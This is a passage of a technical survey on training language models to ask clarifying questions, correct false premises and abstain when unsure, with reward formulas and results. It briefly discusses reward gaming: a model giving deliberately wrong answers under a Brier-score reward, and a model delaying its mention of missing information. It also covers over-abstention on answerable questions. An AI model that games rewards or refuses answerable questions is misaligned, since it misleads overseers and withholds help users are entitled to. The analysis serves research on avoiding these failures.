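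The final model still asks for clarification too often. About 16% of the PACIFIC questions are ambiguous, so at these rates the model would make about 140 necessary requests for clarification and 218 unnecessary ones for every 1,000 questions it received. The results depend heavily on the starting model. The same training applied to Gemma-2-9B produced a model that asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous questions and only 3.1% of clear ones.

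### Why clarification examples alone are not enough

In several experiments, supervised fine-tuning on clarification targets helped little or made the model worse, while reinforcement learning gave large gains:

| Study | Measure | Starting point | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Share of a writing checklist satisfied | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
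| Chen and colleagues | Mathematics problems solved | 15.2% | 9.7% | 32.7% |
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues | Software bugs fixed | 22.4% | 24.2% | 36.8% |
| Li and colleagues | F1 on financial questions | 0.312 | 0.581 | 0.795 |

The starting point is the untrained model, except in the third row, where it is a coding agent that receives no clarification. In the last row, supervised fine-tuning improved the answers, but the model never asked a question, even though its training data included about 1,300 clarification conversations.

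One possible reason is that the training questions benefit from hindsight. Huang and colleagues showed a language model the hidden information before it wrote the example conversations, so some of its questions may be ones that nobody would think to ask without that information. Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed questions that mentioned things found only in the full bug report, but their fine-tuned model still improved little, so hindsight can't be the whole explanation.

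Another possible reason is that the model learns to write the user's side of the conversation. Chen and colleagues computed the fine-tuning loss on the simulated user's replies as well as the model's own words. This could encourage a failure that Li and colleagues describe, in which a model asks a question and then invents the user's reply. A simple precaution is to exclude the user's words from the loss, as Chen and colleagues did in their reinforcement learning stage.

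Supervised fine-tuning can still be a useful first step. Three of the four groups in the table used it before reinforcement learning, partly to teach the model the format. Huang and colleagues skipped it and still got a large gain.

#### Rewarding the question or the result

Huang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 to any question that the simulated user could answer from the hidden information. GPT-4o wrote the final text for every method, so differences in the scores came from the questions and replies. Three annotators compared 30 sets of questions from the trained 7-billion-parameter model and OpenAI's o3-mini. They preferred the trained model's questions 62% of the time and o3-mini's 20%.

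This reward doesn't check whether a question makes sense to the user. In a lesson-planning task, the trained model asked "How can I create a flexible lesson-plan framework" that adapts to students' engagement. This is a strange question for an assistant to ask a teacher, though a teacher might ask it of an assistant. A simulated user can still answer it by looking for hidden sentences that match.

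Vijayvargiya and colleagues also reward the questions themselves, because running a coding agent after every training attempt would cost too much. Their reward gives equal weight to four properties:

- The bug report doesn't already answer the question.
- The question isn't generic or repetitive.
- The full report contains the answer, which stands in for whether a user could know it.
- The question asks for a kind of information that affects whether the agent fixes the bug.

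On 250 shortened bug reports, an agent fixed 36.8% of bugs when the trained 8-billion-parameter model asked the clarifying questions, and 35.6% when GPT-5 asked them. The sample is too small to tell these success rates apart, but the trained model asked about 41% fewer questions, averaging 3.0 to GPT-5's 5.1. With the full reports, the agent fixed 41.6% of bugs.

One report described unwanted spaces in a PDF. The trained model generated a request for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output. GPT-5's questions included one about whether the spaces were explicit or came from TeX "glue", stretchable spacing that most users wouldn't know how to identify.

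When Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed the third property from the reward, success fell to 24.4%. They conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent. Their other results make this doubtful. The share of answerable questions fell only from 37.3% to 34.1%, and GPT-5 nano, with a similar share of 33.9%, still raised success to 29.6%.

The fourth property depends on a ranking of how much each kind of information matters. Error messages rank first, but the confidence intervals in the ranking overlap. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also argue that people most often leave out the less useful information, but they contradict themselves on this point, reporting in one place that 65% of poorly specified reports lacked error information and in another that 65% lacked the expected behaviour.

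M R and colleagues instead reward the full image description that the model writes after asking its questions. The reward is the share of hidden details that the description contains. When Qwen3-8B could ask one question per hidden detail, training raised this share from 27.7% to 78.2%. When it could ask no questions, the share was 14.8% before training and 13.6% afterwards. This control shows that the model learned to get information from the user rather than to guess better.

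Some of the gain may come from longer questions, which may have covered several details at once. The trained models' questions were 22 to 37 words longer on average, depending on the test. Still, in a study with 76 people, the trained model helped participants match a target image more closely, with fewer questions and in less time. The model kept asking until the participant stopped it or it reached 15 questions.

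When the model had to decide when to stop asking questions, it usually stopped too early. The share of details it recovered was 7 to 13 percentage points lower than when it had to ask one question for each detail. This isn't surprising, since the number of questions was fixed during training and the model wasn't trained to decide when to stop. Training with simulated users who lost patience didn't help. When tested with impatient users, that model recovered 65.9% of the details, compared with 69.1% for the model trained with patient users.

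### Teaching a model to correct false premises

*Won't Get Fooled Again* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) defines a false-premise question as one that assumes something false. For example, "How many eyes does the sun have?" assumes that the sun has eyes. "Does the sun have eyes?" doesn't assume this, so the right response is "no". Hu and colleagues observed that language models of the time could judge such facts correctly but still failed on questions that assumed the opposite.

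Half of the 4,730 questions in their dataset, FalseQA, have false premises, and the other half are answerable questions built from the same templates, according to *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (2023). For example, "List a few reasons why drinking water causes cancer" needs a correction, while the same request about smoking needs an ordinary answer. Because the wording is almost identical, a model trained on both has to tell them apart using what it knows about water and smoking.

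The labels still need checking. When Du and Hu prepared a subset of FalseQA, they found "How to light and put out the fire at the same time?" among both the false-premise and the true-premise questions. Training on duplicates like this would teach the model both to correct a question's premise and to answer as if the premise were true.

#### False-premise heads

Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied why models accept premises that contradict their own knowledge in *Whispers that Shake Foundations*. They collected facts that Llama-2 chat models could state when asked directly, changed one detail in each, and built a question around the altered fact. On 4,004 of these questions about films, the 13-billion-parameter model gave the correct detail only 24.3% of the time.

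They traced part of the problem to a few attention heads. To measure the influence of one head, they ran the model three times:

1. They ran it on the original question and saved the output of every head.
2. They replaced the false detail with a placeholder such as "XX" and saved the outputs again.
3. They ran the original question once more, using the placeholder version's output for one head and the original outputs for all the others.

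If the correct detail became more probable in the third run, that head had been passing on interference from the false detail. A few heads, mostly in the first half of the network, had much more influence than the rest. Yuan and colleagues called them false-premise heads.

They then switched these heads off at the tokens of the false detail. In the 7-billion-parameter model, switching off five heads raised accuracy on the film questions from 46.5% to 77.7%, while switching off random heads left it at 46.2%. Heads chosen using questions about prizes worked about equally well on films. In the larger model, accuracy rose from 24.3% to 59.0%.

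This is good evidence that the heads contribute to the errors, but the method isn't a practical fix. It only works if the false words in the question are already known. The scoring also accepts any response that contains the correct detail, so a model that changed 1920 to 1921 without pointing out the mistake would pass. Yuan and colleagues report no tests on questions with true premises, where switching off the same heads might hide useful information.

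The method used to build the questions may be more useful for training. A developer can start from facts the model already knows, write one question with the true detail and one with a false detail for each fact, and use a correction as the target for the second. This teaches the model to apply knowledge it has. If the model didn't know the fact, the same target could teach it to contradict users without any basis.

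#### Challenging premises that are true

A model trained only on false premises can reduce its loss by challenging every question. This form of over-abstention can be a serious problem because most questions have true premises. In *CREPE*, about 25% of the questions had false ones. On 1,000 questions with the same mix, a model that corrects 80% of false premises and wrongly challenges 20% of true ones would make 200 valid corrections and 150 mistaken ones. If it challenged only 5% of true premises, it would make about 38 mistaken corrections.

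A test set with equal numbers of true and false premises understates this problem. With 500 of each, the first model would make 400 valid corrections and 100 mistaken ones, so 20% of its corrections would be wrong instead of 43%. Paired data are useful for training, but the model also needs testing on a realistic mix.

The true half should include facts that sound unlikely. "How many hearts does an octopus have?" resembles the question about the sun's eyes, but octopuses do have hearts, three of them. Without examples like this, a model could learn to challenge any unusual premise. Preference pairs can also discourage this if, for questions with true premises, the preferred response is a direct answer and the rejected one is an unnecessary correction.

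#### More recent work

Obvious examples probably teach current models little. *MultiHoax* (2025) notes that recent models easily handle many of the false-premise questions that fooled earlier ones, and argues for subtler questions whose errors take several facts to expose.

Some newer methods make the model check the question before answering it. *Knowledge-Augmented Question Error Correction for Chinese Question Answer System with QuestionRAG* (2025) trains a model on both faulty and error-free questions, using supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The model first decides whether the question contains an error, then locates it and writes a corrected version. The method targets question errors in general, but the same steps would also suit false premises. *Judge Before Answer* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to false-premise questions for models that process both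 images and text, using a dataset with 13 subtypes. A developer can also skip training the check and use a probe to trigger it at inference time.

Training data should include false premises in tasks as well as in questions. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) reports that routine task requests suppress corrections that a model would otherwise make. A model might therefore correct a direct question about Curie's third Nobel Prize but still write a speech celebrating it. The paper tests ways to restore the correction without training, using 134 requests with false premises. It measures corrections, general ability, text quality and cost, but none of these would show whether a model had started to challenge true claims.

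There is much less evidence on training text models to correct false premises than on training them to ask for clarification. Developers still need to know how many true premises a trained model challenges for each false one it corrects.

### Does training on one kind of question help with others?

Clarification skills learned in one subject can carry over to another. Chen and colleagues trained a model on conversations about mathematics and then tested it on other tasks. On two sets of mathematics problems with missing premises, accuracy rose from 8.6% to 15.8% on one and from 7.7% to 25.0% on the other when the model could question a simulated user.

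Chen and colleagues also tested the trained model on Abg-CoQA, which contains ambiguous and clear questions about passages. The model asked for clarification on 49.5% of the ambiguous questions and 29.5% of the clear ones, compared with 15.4% and 4.4% for GPT-4o. It separated the two kinds somewhat better than GPT-4o, but it also asked for clarification on clear questions nearly seven times as often, as one would expect from its reward. They don't report how the starting model did here, so it isn't clear how much of the difference came from training.

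Their gains on general knowledge are easier to misread because the simulated user may have supplied the answers. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 19.8% to 25.6% with a weak simulated user and to 45.5% with GPT-4o mini, which could answer 81.4% of these questions by itself. A real person who asks a trivia question usually doesn't know the answer, so a model that doesn't know it needs to say so or search.

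Li and colleagues also describe their method as transferring across datasets, but they retrained the model on each one. Their results show that the method works on different datasets, but not that a model can apply what it learned on one dataset to another. In a separate test without retraining, the PACIFIC model asked for clarification on 5.6% of TriviaQA questions and 9.4% of Natural Questions questions. Its answers were about as accurate as before training, so it had at least not learned to ask about everything.

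These experiments test models only on underspecified questions or on whether they can still answer ordinary ones. None shows that learning to clarify makes a model better at correcting false premises, or the reverse. Indirect evidence suggests that any carry-over is limited. Knowledge-weighted fine-tuning taught a model to mark facts it didn't know, but not to recognise SelfAware's unanswerable questions. Luo and colleagues selected examples mainly for unknown answers and false premises, and these brought no consistent benefit on underspecified questions.

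The directions that Du and Hu computed from impossible mathematics identified some false premises, so the internal signals for the two may overlap. But a model has to learn different responses, and a shared signal isn't enough for it to learn whether to ask, correct or decline. A developer should therefore train on every kind of question that matters for the application and test each one separately. Leaving one kind out of training and then testing on it would directly measure how much carries over from the others.

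## Rewarding abstention in reinforcement learning

In the clarification experiments, reinforcement learning usually worked better than supervised fine-tuning. Whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to abstain depends on how the reward for abstaining compares with the rewards for correct and wrong answers. Under the most common reward, a guess never scores lower than an abstention.

### The break-even rule

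Suppose a model earns a reward of c for a correct answer, w for a wrong one and a for abstaining. If its answer has a probability p of being correct, answering earns pc + (1 − p)w on average. Answering is therefore better than abstaining when

pc + (1 − p)w > a

Subtracting w from both sides and dividing by c − w gives the break-even rule:

p > (a − w) / (c − w)

| Correct (c) | Wrong (w) | Abstain (a) | Answering pays if p is above |
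|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −3 | 0 | 0.75 |

Only the relative differences between the rewards matter. Rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer and 0.5 for abstaining give the same threshold for answering as rewards of 1, −1 and 0. A developer can therefore discourage guessing either by penalising wrong answers or by giving partial credit for abstaining.

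The first row is ordinary right-or-wrong grading. A guess with a 1% chance of being correct scores 0.01 on average, and "I don't know" scores 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that hallucinations persist because of this grading. They trace hallucinations to the first stage of training, in which a model that can't distinguish false statements from facts will produce some of both. Later training could correct this, but developers compete on tests that reward guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam among the widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

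Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how existing benchmarks are scored instead of adding more hallucination tests. They make a similar case in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). The problem is more direct in reinforcement learning, where a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including abstention, is used to update the model's weights.

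*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues that sets the penalty for a wrong answer based on the desired confidence threshold, t. A correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t). Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining when p, the probability of being correct, is above t. A threshold of 75% requires a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 90% requires a penalty of 9.

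The rule describes the best behaviour for a model that can estimate p for each question. A model that can't tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones has to use its average accuracy as p for every question, so its best policy is to answer everything or nothing.

### Ternary rewards

A ternary reward has separate values for correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Jha and colleagues fixed the first two at 1 and −1 and varied the third, which puts the break-even point at (1 + a)/2. They trained two small models with GRPO on medical exam questions that had four options plus "I don't know". The last two columns show the percentages of questions that each model answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined:

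| Reward for abstaining | Break-even point | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The break-even rule explains much of this table. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so when the reward for abstaining is −0.5, abstaining is never better than guessing, and neither model abstained. Granite answered 47% of the questions correctly before training. With a break-even point of 65%, it should decline every question unless it can identify which of its answers are more likely to be correct, and it did decline every question.

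Qwen3-4B started with 67.5% correct and 32.5% wrong. After training with a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, it had 48.0% correct and 10.3% wrong. Abstaining on a random 41% of questions would have left about 40% correct and 19% wrong, so the model had some ability to identify the questions it would get wrong.

Jha and colleagues conclude that abstention rewards from about −0.25 to 0.3 reduce wrong answers on multiple-choice tasks without severe losses in accuracy. This conclusion is optimistic even for Qwen3-4B and doesn't hold for Granite, whose correct answers fell to 15% with a reward of 0. A developer can use the rule to choose a reward, but should first check on how many questions the model's accuracy is above the break-even point. The test set was too small for small differences in the table to mean much.

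### The hallucination tax

Reinforcement learning for mathematics normally uses only problems that have answers, so it can make a model less likely to say "I don't know" even when that would be appropriate. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) named this effect and measured it in four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The study used PPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each response with a learned estimate of the expected reward.

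Abstention fell in every model on all three sets of unanswerable questions. On UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems, for example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards.

To counter this, Shi and colleagues built a dataset called Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM). They asked o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to alter competition problems to make them unanswerable. It could delete a key fact, make one vague, add an unrealistic condition, ask about something not in the problem, or remove the question.

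In one original problem, a blackboard shows consecutive whole numbers starting from 1. Someone erases one number, and the rest average 35 7/17. The numbers must have been 1 to 69, with 7 erased. If the problem doesn't give the starting number, it has no single answer, because 27 to 44 with 37 erased fits equally well. Given this altered version, a model trained in the ordinary way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37, while a model trained with SUM replied "I don't know".

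Two of the researchers checked a sample of 300 altered problems and judged 87% of o3-mini's alterations and 67% of GPT-4o's correct. At o3-mini's rate, about one in eight SUM problems has a faulty label. If such a problem still has an answer, a model that finds it gets no reward.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the ordinary training problems with SUM problems. The table compares ordinary training with the mixed version. The last column averages the accuracies they report for five sets of answerable problems:

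| Model | Abstained on UMWP | Abstained on SelfAware | Accuracy on answerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 52.8% → 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 53.4% → 49.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 33.8% → 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 49.4% → 47.2% |

Adding SUM clearly changed how often the three larger models abstained, but it also lowered their accuracy by 2 to 4 points. The drop was larger on one set of 40 competition problems, where the Qwen models lost 7 to 10 points.

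Shi and colleagues also conclude from the SelfAware results that models trained on mathematics learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge in general. But they used only SelfAware's unanswerable questions, so a model that abstained on 99% of them could also abstain on many answerable questions.

Replacing 1% of the training data with SUM problems had little effect. For Qwen2.5-7B, abstention on unanswerable questions reached about 80% with a 10% share of SUM problems and 95% with a 30% share. A 50% share did not increase abstention further, and accuracy on answerable problems was about 45%, compared with 55% without SUM. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B hardly learned to abstain until the share reached 30%.

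#### What this reward teaches

The reward is 1 for a correct answer to an answerable problem, 1 for "I don't know" on an unanswerable one, and 0 for everything else. Let q be the probability that the problem is unanswerable and p the probability that the model solves it if it is answerable. Answering earns (1 − q)p on average and abstaining earns q, so answering pays when

(1 − q)p > q, which means q < p / (1 + p)

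A model that solves every answerable problem should abstain only when its estimated probability that a problem is unanswerable exceeds one half. If it solves only half of the answerable problems, it should abstain when that probability exceeds one third.

This also suggests why larger shares of SUM problems reduce accuracy. If a model can't tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones, q is the share of unanswerable problems in training. With a 10% share, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining if p is above 11%. With a 30% share, p has to be above 43%, and with a 50% share answering never has the higher expected reward. The models could partly tell the problems apart, so the real effect was weaker, but a higher share still makes abstaining the better choice on more of the difficult answerable problems.

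The model earns no reward for declining an answerable question that it would get wrong. If it is sure that a question has an answer, q is close to 0, and even a 2% chance of guessing correctly makes answering the better choice. This reward therefore trains the model to recognise unanswerable questions, but not to abstain when a question has an answer that it doesn't know. To train that as well, the reward for saying "I don't know" to an answerable question has to be higher than the reward for a wrong answer.

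### When training stalls

A reward for abstaining has no effect if the model never abstains during training. GRPO calculates each response's advantage by comparing its reward with the group's mean. If the model answers an unanswerable question in all eight responses, they all earn 0, so every advantage is 0 and training on that question doesn't make "I don't know" more likely.

If each response abstains with probability s, a group of eight contains at least one abstention with probability 1 − (1 − s)⁸:

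| Chance that one response abstains | Chance of at least one abstention in eight |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.03% | 0.2% |

The last row matches Granite's starting point on competition mathematics in the experiments by Jha and colleagues. Before training, Granite abstained on only 0.03% of problems, even though the prompt invited it to abstain when uncertain. After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, its share of correct answers rose from 46% to 66%, but it never abstained in the test. The groups contained both correct and wrong answers, so training could improve accuracy, but they almost never contained an abstention to reinforce.

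Training can also get stuck with the model always abstaining. When Granite declined every medical question, all the responses in a group presumably earned the same reward, so nothing pushed the model back towards answering.

The usual remedy is a supervised warm-up, fine-tuning the model on abstention targets first so that abstentions appear among its sampled responses. Poor targets can damage the model. Jha and colleagues gave Granite a warm-up on R-Tuning labels and then tried many abstention rewards on the mathematics problems. With a reward of −0.95, abstaining was hardly better than a wrong answer, and the model attempted nearly every problem. It got 25% right, compared with 46% before any training.

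That loss of skill may explain much of the abstention at higher rewards. With a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, answering breaks even at 37.5% accuracy. The original model's average accuracy was above that threshold, but the damaged model fell below it and abstained on 81% of problems.

### Abstain-R1

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) used a warm-up that included worked reasoning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 examples written by DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. For unanswerable questions, the target response was "I don't know", followed by a description of the missing information or a request for it. They then ran GRPO on SUM problems and their answerable originals, with about 30% of the questions unanswerable.

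Besides a point for correct formatting, their reward was:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable question | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unanswerable question | none exists | 0 | 0.3, plus 0.7 for identifying the problem |

One question gives the equation cos(arctan(x)) = x and asks for x² + y without defining y. The model receives a reward of 0.3 for answering "I don't know" and 1 if it also explains that y is undefined. A small language model judges whether the explanation matches a reference, so the reward depends on both the decision to decline and the explanation.

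The table shows results on about 2,900 test questions, all as percentages:

| Version | Answerable: correct | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined and problem identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Starting model, five examples in the prompt | 50.4 | 23.2 | 59.2 | 44.4 |
| Warm-up only | 55.4 | 17.3 | 51.9 | 37.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 53.3 | 12.5 | 65.1 | 8.5 |
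| Both, without the reward for explanations | 55.9 | 17.2 | 64.5 | 50.2 |
| Both (Abstain-R1) | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |

Without a warm-up, the results of reinforcement learning depended heavily on the model's starting behaviour. The original model already said "I don't know" fairly often, though mostly to the wrong questions, so there were abstentions to reward, and training raised the abstention rate on unanswerable questions to 65.1%. The original model almost never identified what information was missing, and training raised that rate to only 8.5%.

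Liang and colleagues say that their method preserves performance on answerable questions, since accuracy rose from 48.8% to 57.2%. For a developer deciding whether to include unanswerable questions in training, the last row is a better comparison. Training without them raised accuracy to 67.5%, about ten points higher than when the model was also taught to abstain. Five examples in the prompt achieved much of the improvement without any training (second row).

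The penalty for declining answerable questions limits over-abstention. When Liang and colleagues removed it, the model declined 82.4% of unanswerable questions but also 36.2% of answerable ones, and accuracy fell to 46.1%. This happens because removing the penalty lowers the break-even value of q, above which the model should abstain. If the model solves half of the answerable questions and always identifies the problem in an unanswerable one, the break-even value falls from three fifths to one third.

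But under the same penalty, a model with no chance of solving an answerable problem earns 0 for a wrong answer and −1 for admitting ignorance. This reward therefore discourages the model from abstaining on answerable problems it cannot solve, whereas SUM's reward does not account for the limits of the model's knowledge.

The improvement was smaller on Abstain-QA, a benchmark not used in training. Abstain-R1 declined 40.1% of the unanswerable questions there, up from 30.0%, and 16.8% of the answerable ones, up from 15.3%. On the main test, it declined 68.1% of unanswerable questions, while the much larger DeepSeek-R1 declined 52.2%. Abstain-R1 had an advantage on that test, which was built from the same sources and by the same procedure as its warm-up data.

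Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, applied a similar two-stage method to questions about dates, such as who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967, when she had no spouse. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, adding reinforcement learning raised the rate of correct abstention by 20% over supervised fine-tuning alone, but they still found signs of overconfidence. Their reward may contribute, since an exact answer earns 2 and a correct abstention earns 1. Under this reward, a model that always solves answerable questions scores best by answering whenever q, the probability that a question is unanswerable, is below two thirds.

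### Rewarding efficient reasoning

Reasoning models often detect that a question lacks information but continue reasoning anyway. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found that models needed at most about the first quarter of their written reasoning to identify the missing information. They then sometimes filled the gap with an estimate, such as a typical number of students on a campus. In a study, 83 people spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

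Their reward, named SURE, penalises the reasoning that follows the first mention of missing information:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × correct − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer or an appropriate abstention and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. A language model identifies that sentence.

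Suppose the 10th sentence of a response identifies the gap, but the response ends only after 40 sentences, with a correct abstention. The penalised share is 30/40, so the reward is 0.625. Stopping after 12 sentences would have raised it to 0.917. Correct responses always earn more than 0.5, the most an incorrect response can earn, so a short incorrect response never scores higher than a long correct one.

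A model could also raise its reward by delaying the first mention of the gap. Tsvilodub and colleagues checked for this and found that the mention stayed in about the same place or moved earlier, while the reasoning became shorter.

They trained three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, and compared SURE with two simpler rewards:

| Reward | Accuracy on answerable questions | Reasoning tokens, unanswerable | Reasoning tokens, answerable |
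|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting models) | baseline | 1,261 | 1,055 |
| Correctness only | −2 points | 1,170 | 1,068 |
| Correctness and a length penalty | −9 points | 243 | 275 |
| SURE | −3 points | 591 | 689 |

The average gain in abstention on unanswerable questions is 14.7% in the paper's abstract and 17.5 percentage points in its results. All three rewards favor correct abstentions and all three improved abstention, so much of the gain probably comes from that shared feature. SURE's clearer benefit is that it shortened the reasoning by 44% with a much smaller loss of accuracy than the length penalty.

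About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable. A model that couldn't distinguish them from the answerable ones would have received the most reward by declining every question, so the small loss of accuracy suggests that these models could. However, the training and test questions came from the same benchmarks, and the distinction may be harder to make on other questions.

### Rewarding agreement between sampled answers

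SUM's reward, Abstain-R1 and SURE give a model no incentive to decline an answerable question that it would get wrong. An and Xu address the knowledge boundary by rewarding a model for judging its own consistency. For each question, the model writes ten responses, each with an answer marked "sure" or "unsure". A second model groups the responses whose answers have the same meaning. A response earns a confidence reward of 1 if it is marked "sure" and its group has at least five responses, or if it is marked "unsure" and its group has fewer.

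Suppose six of the ten responses give Christoph Schlingensief's occupation as director, three as actor and one as painter. The model should say "sure" in the six and "unsure" in the other four. This reward treats each answer separately, whereas earlier methods gave the whole question a single label based on how varied the answers were. The reward also changes as the model does, so labels can't go out of date as they do in a fixed dataset.

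Like other measures of confidence, agreement can't detect a misconception that the model repeats every time. A model can also earn the reward by giving inconsistent wrong answers and marking them all "unsure". When An and Xu trained with no separate reward for correct answers, the model abstained on almost everything. They therefore added a reward for accuracy, so the method still needs reference answers.

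They trained on Pararel, a set of simple factual questions, and tested on other datasets as well. Their reliability score combines answering the questions that the model knew before training with abstaining on those it didn't. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Method | Reliability, Pararel | Reliability, TriviaQA | Accuracy, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 68.4 |
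| R-Tuning | 79.0 | 49.5 | 26.3 |
| GRPO with one uncertainty label per question | 73.9 | 65.0 | 47.3 |
| An and Xu's reward | 74.3 | 70.8 | 61.7 |

R-Tuning did best on the training dataset, but on TriviaQA it declined to answer far too often. The new reward kept most of the model's accuracy there. Across three datasets not used in training, the accuracy loss ranged from 7 to 15 points for Llama and from less than 1 to 11 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

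An and Xu credit treating each answer separately for the improvement over the other version of GRPO. But that version also used different training data, built from question-level uncertainty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this change. The accuracy reward probably helped too, since giving it more weight raised the reliability score.

### Rewarding stated confidence

Each of these rewards builds a threshold into the model. An alternative is to train the model to state a probability with every answer and let each application decide which answers to withhold. A medical service could require 95% and a quiz game 40%.

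A badly designed reward can encourage deliberate mistakes. If the reward is the Brier score, a standard measure of stated probabilities, an answer given with confidence c earns −(1 − c)² when it is correct and −c² when it is wrong. A model with a 60% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 60% earns −0.24 on average. It would earn more, almost 0, by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a stated confidence near 0.

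Adding 1 for every correct answer removes this incentive. An honest model's average reward is then p², or 0.36 in the example, so it always gains by giving its best answer. Tan and colleagues work out which other rewards have this property, and show that models exploit rewards that lack it on practical datasets. Their analysis assumes that every question has a correct answer, so a developer must still decide how to reward the model on questions that have none.

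## Testing the trained model's behaviour

A test of abstention training needs answerable questions as well as unanswerable ones, because a model that declines everything gets a perfect score on the unanswerable ones. Four measures cover most of what a developer needs to know:

- Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines.
- Abstention precision is the share of the model's abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions.
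- The over-abstention rate is the share of questions the model could have answered correctly that it declines.
- Accuracy on attempted questions is the share of correct answers among the answerable questions it attempts.

Suppose a test has 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions. Before training, the model declines 20 of the answerable questions and 90 of the unanswerable ones. After training, it declines 210 and 255. Of the 500 answerable questions it answered correctly before training, it still answers 410 correctly and declines the other 90.

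| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention recall | 90/300 = 30% | 255/300 = 85% |
| Abstention precision | 90/110 = 82% | 255/465 = 55% |
| Over-abstention rate | – | 90/500 = 18% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 500/680 = 74% | 410/490 = 84% |

The over-abstention rate is the hardest of these to measure because there is no answer to grade when the model declines a question. The table uses the model's answers from before training as a substitute. Many studies instead report the share of answerable questions that the model declines, which here rises from 3% to 30%. That figure exaggerates the harm, because the model got 100 of the 210 declined questions wrong before training. If those 100 abstentions count as appropriate, precision after training is 76% instead of 55%.

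Precision also depends on the share of questions that are unanswerable. If only 50 questions in 1,000 were unanswerable, the trained model would decline about 43 of them along with 285 answerable ones, and its precision would be 13%. Recall and the over-abstention rate don't depend on this share, so they are better for comparing results from different test sets.

Whether the trained model is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. It gives 90 fewer correct answers than before, but its wrong answers fall from 390 to 125, counting every attempt at an unanswerable question as wrong. On this test, the training is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a third as much harm as a correct answer does good.

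### Better discrimination or just more abstention

Recall may have risen from 30% to 85% because the model became more willing to decline, without getting better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The developer could have made the untrained model decline more questions too, by lowering its threshold for abstaining. A fair comparison would set that threshold so that the untrained model also declined 210 answerable questions, then count how many unanswerable ones it declined.

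Abstaining on extra questions at random would have raised the model's recall only to about 50%, so the trained model clearly does better than that. A harder comparison is with the untrained model, given a lower threshold for abstaining. If its tendency to abstain follows a bell curve of the same width for answerable and unanswerable questions, the figures from before training imply that this would give a recall of about 80%. About 50 points of the 55-point rise could therefore come from abstaining more, and only 5 from better telling the two kinds of question apart. With 300 unanswerable questions, a 5-point difference could be due to chance.

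A developer doesn't have to assume bell curves, because the whole trade-off curve is measurable:

1. Choose a score that both versions of the model can produce for every question. The commit-abstain margin works if the logits are available. Otherwise, sample ten responses and count the abstentions.
2. Move the threshold on that score from one extreme to the other. At each setting, record the share of answerable questions declined and the share of unanswerable questions declined.
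3. Plot the two shares against each other for both versions of the model.
4. Compare the curves at the same share of answerable questions declined, and use the same questions for both.

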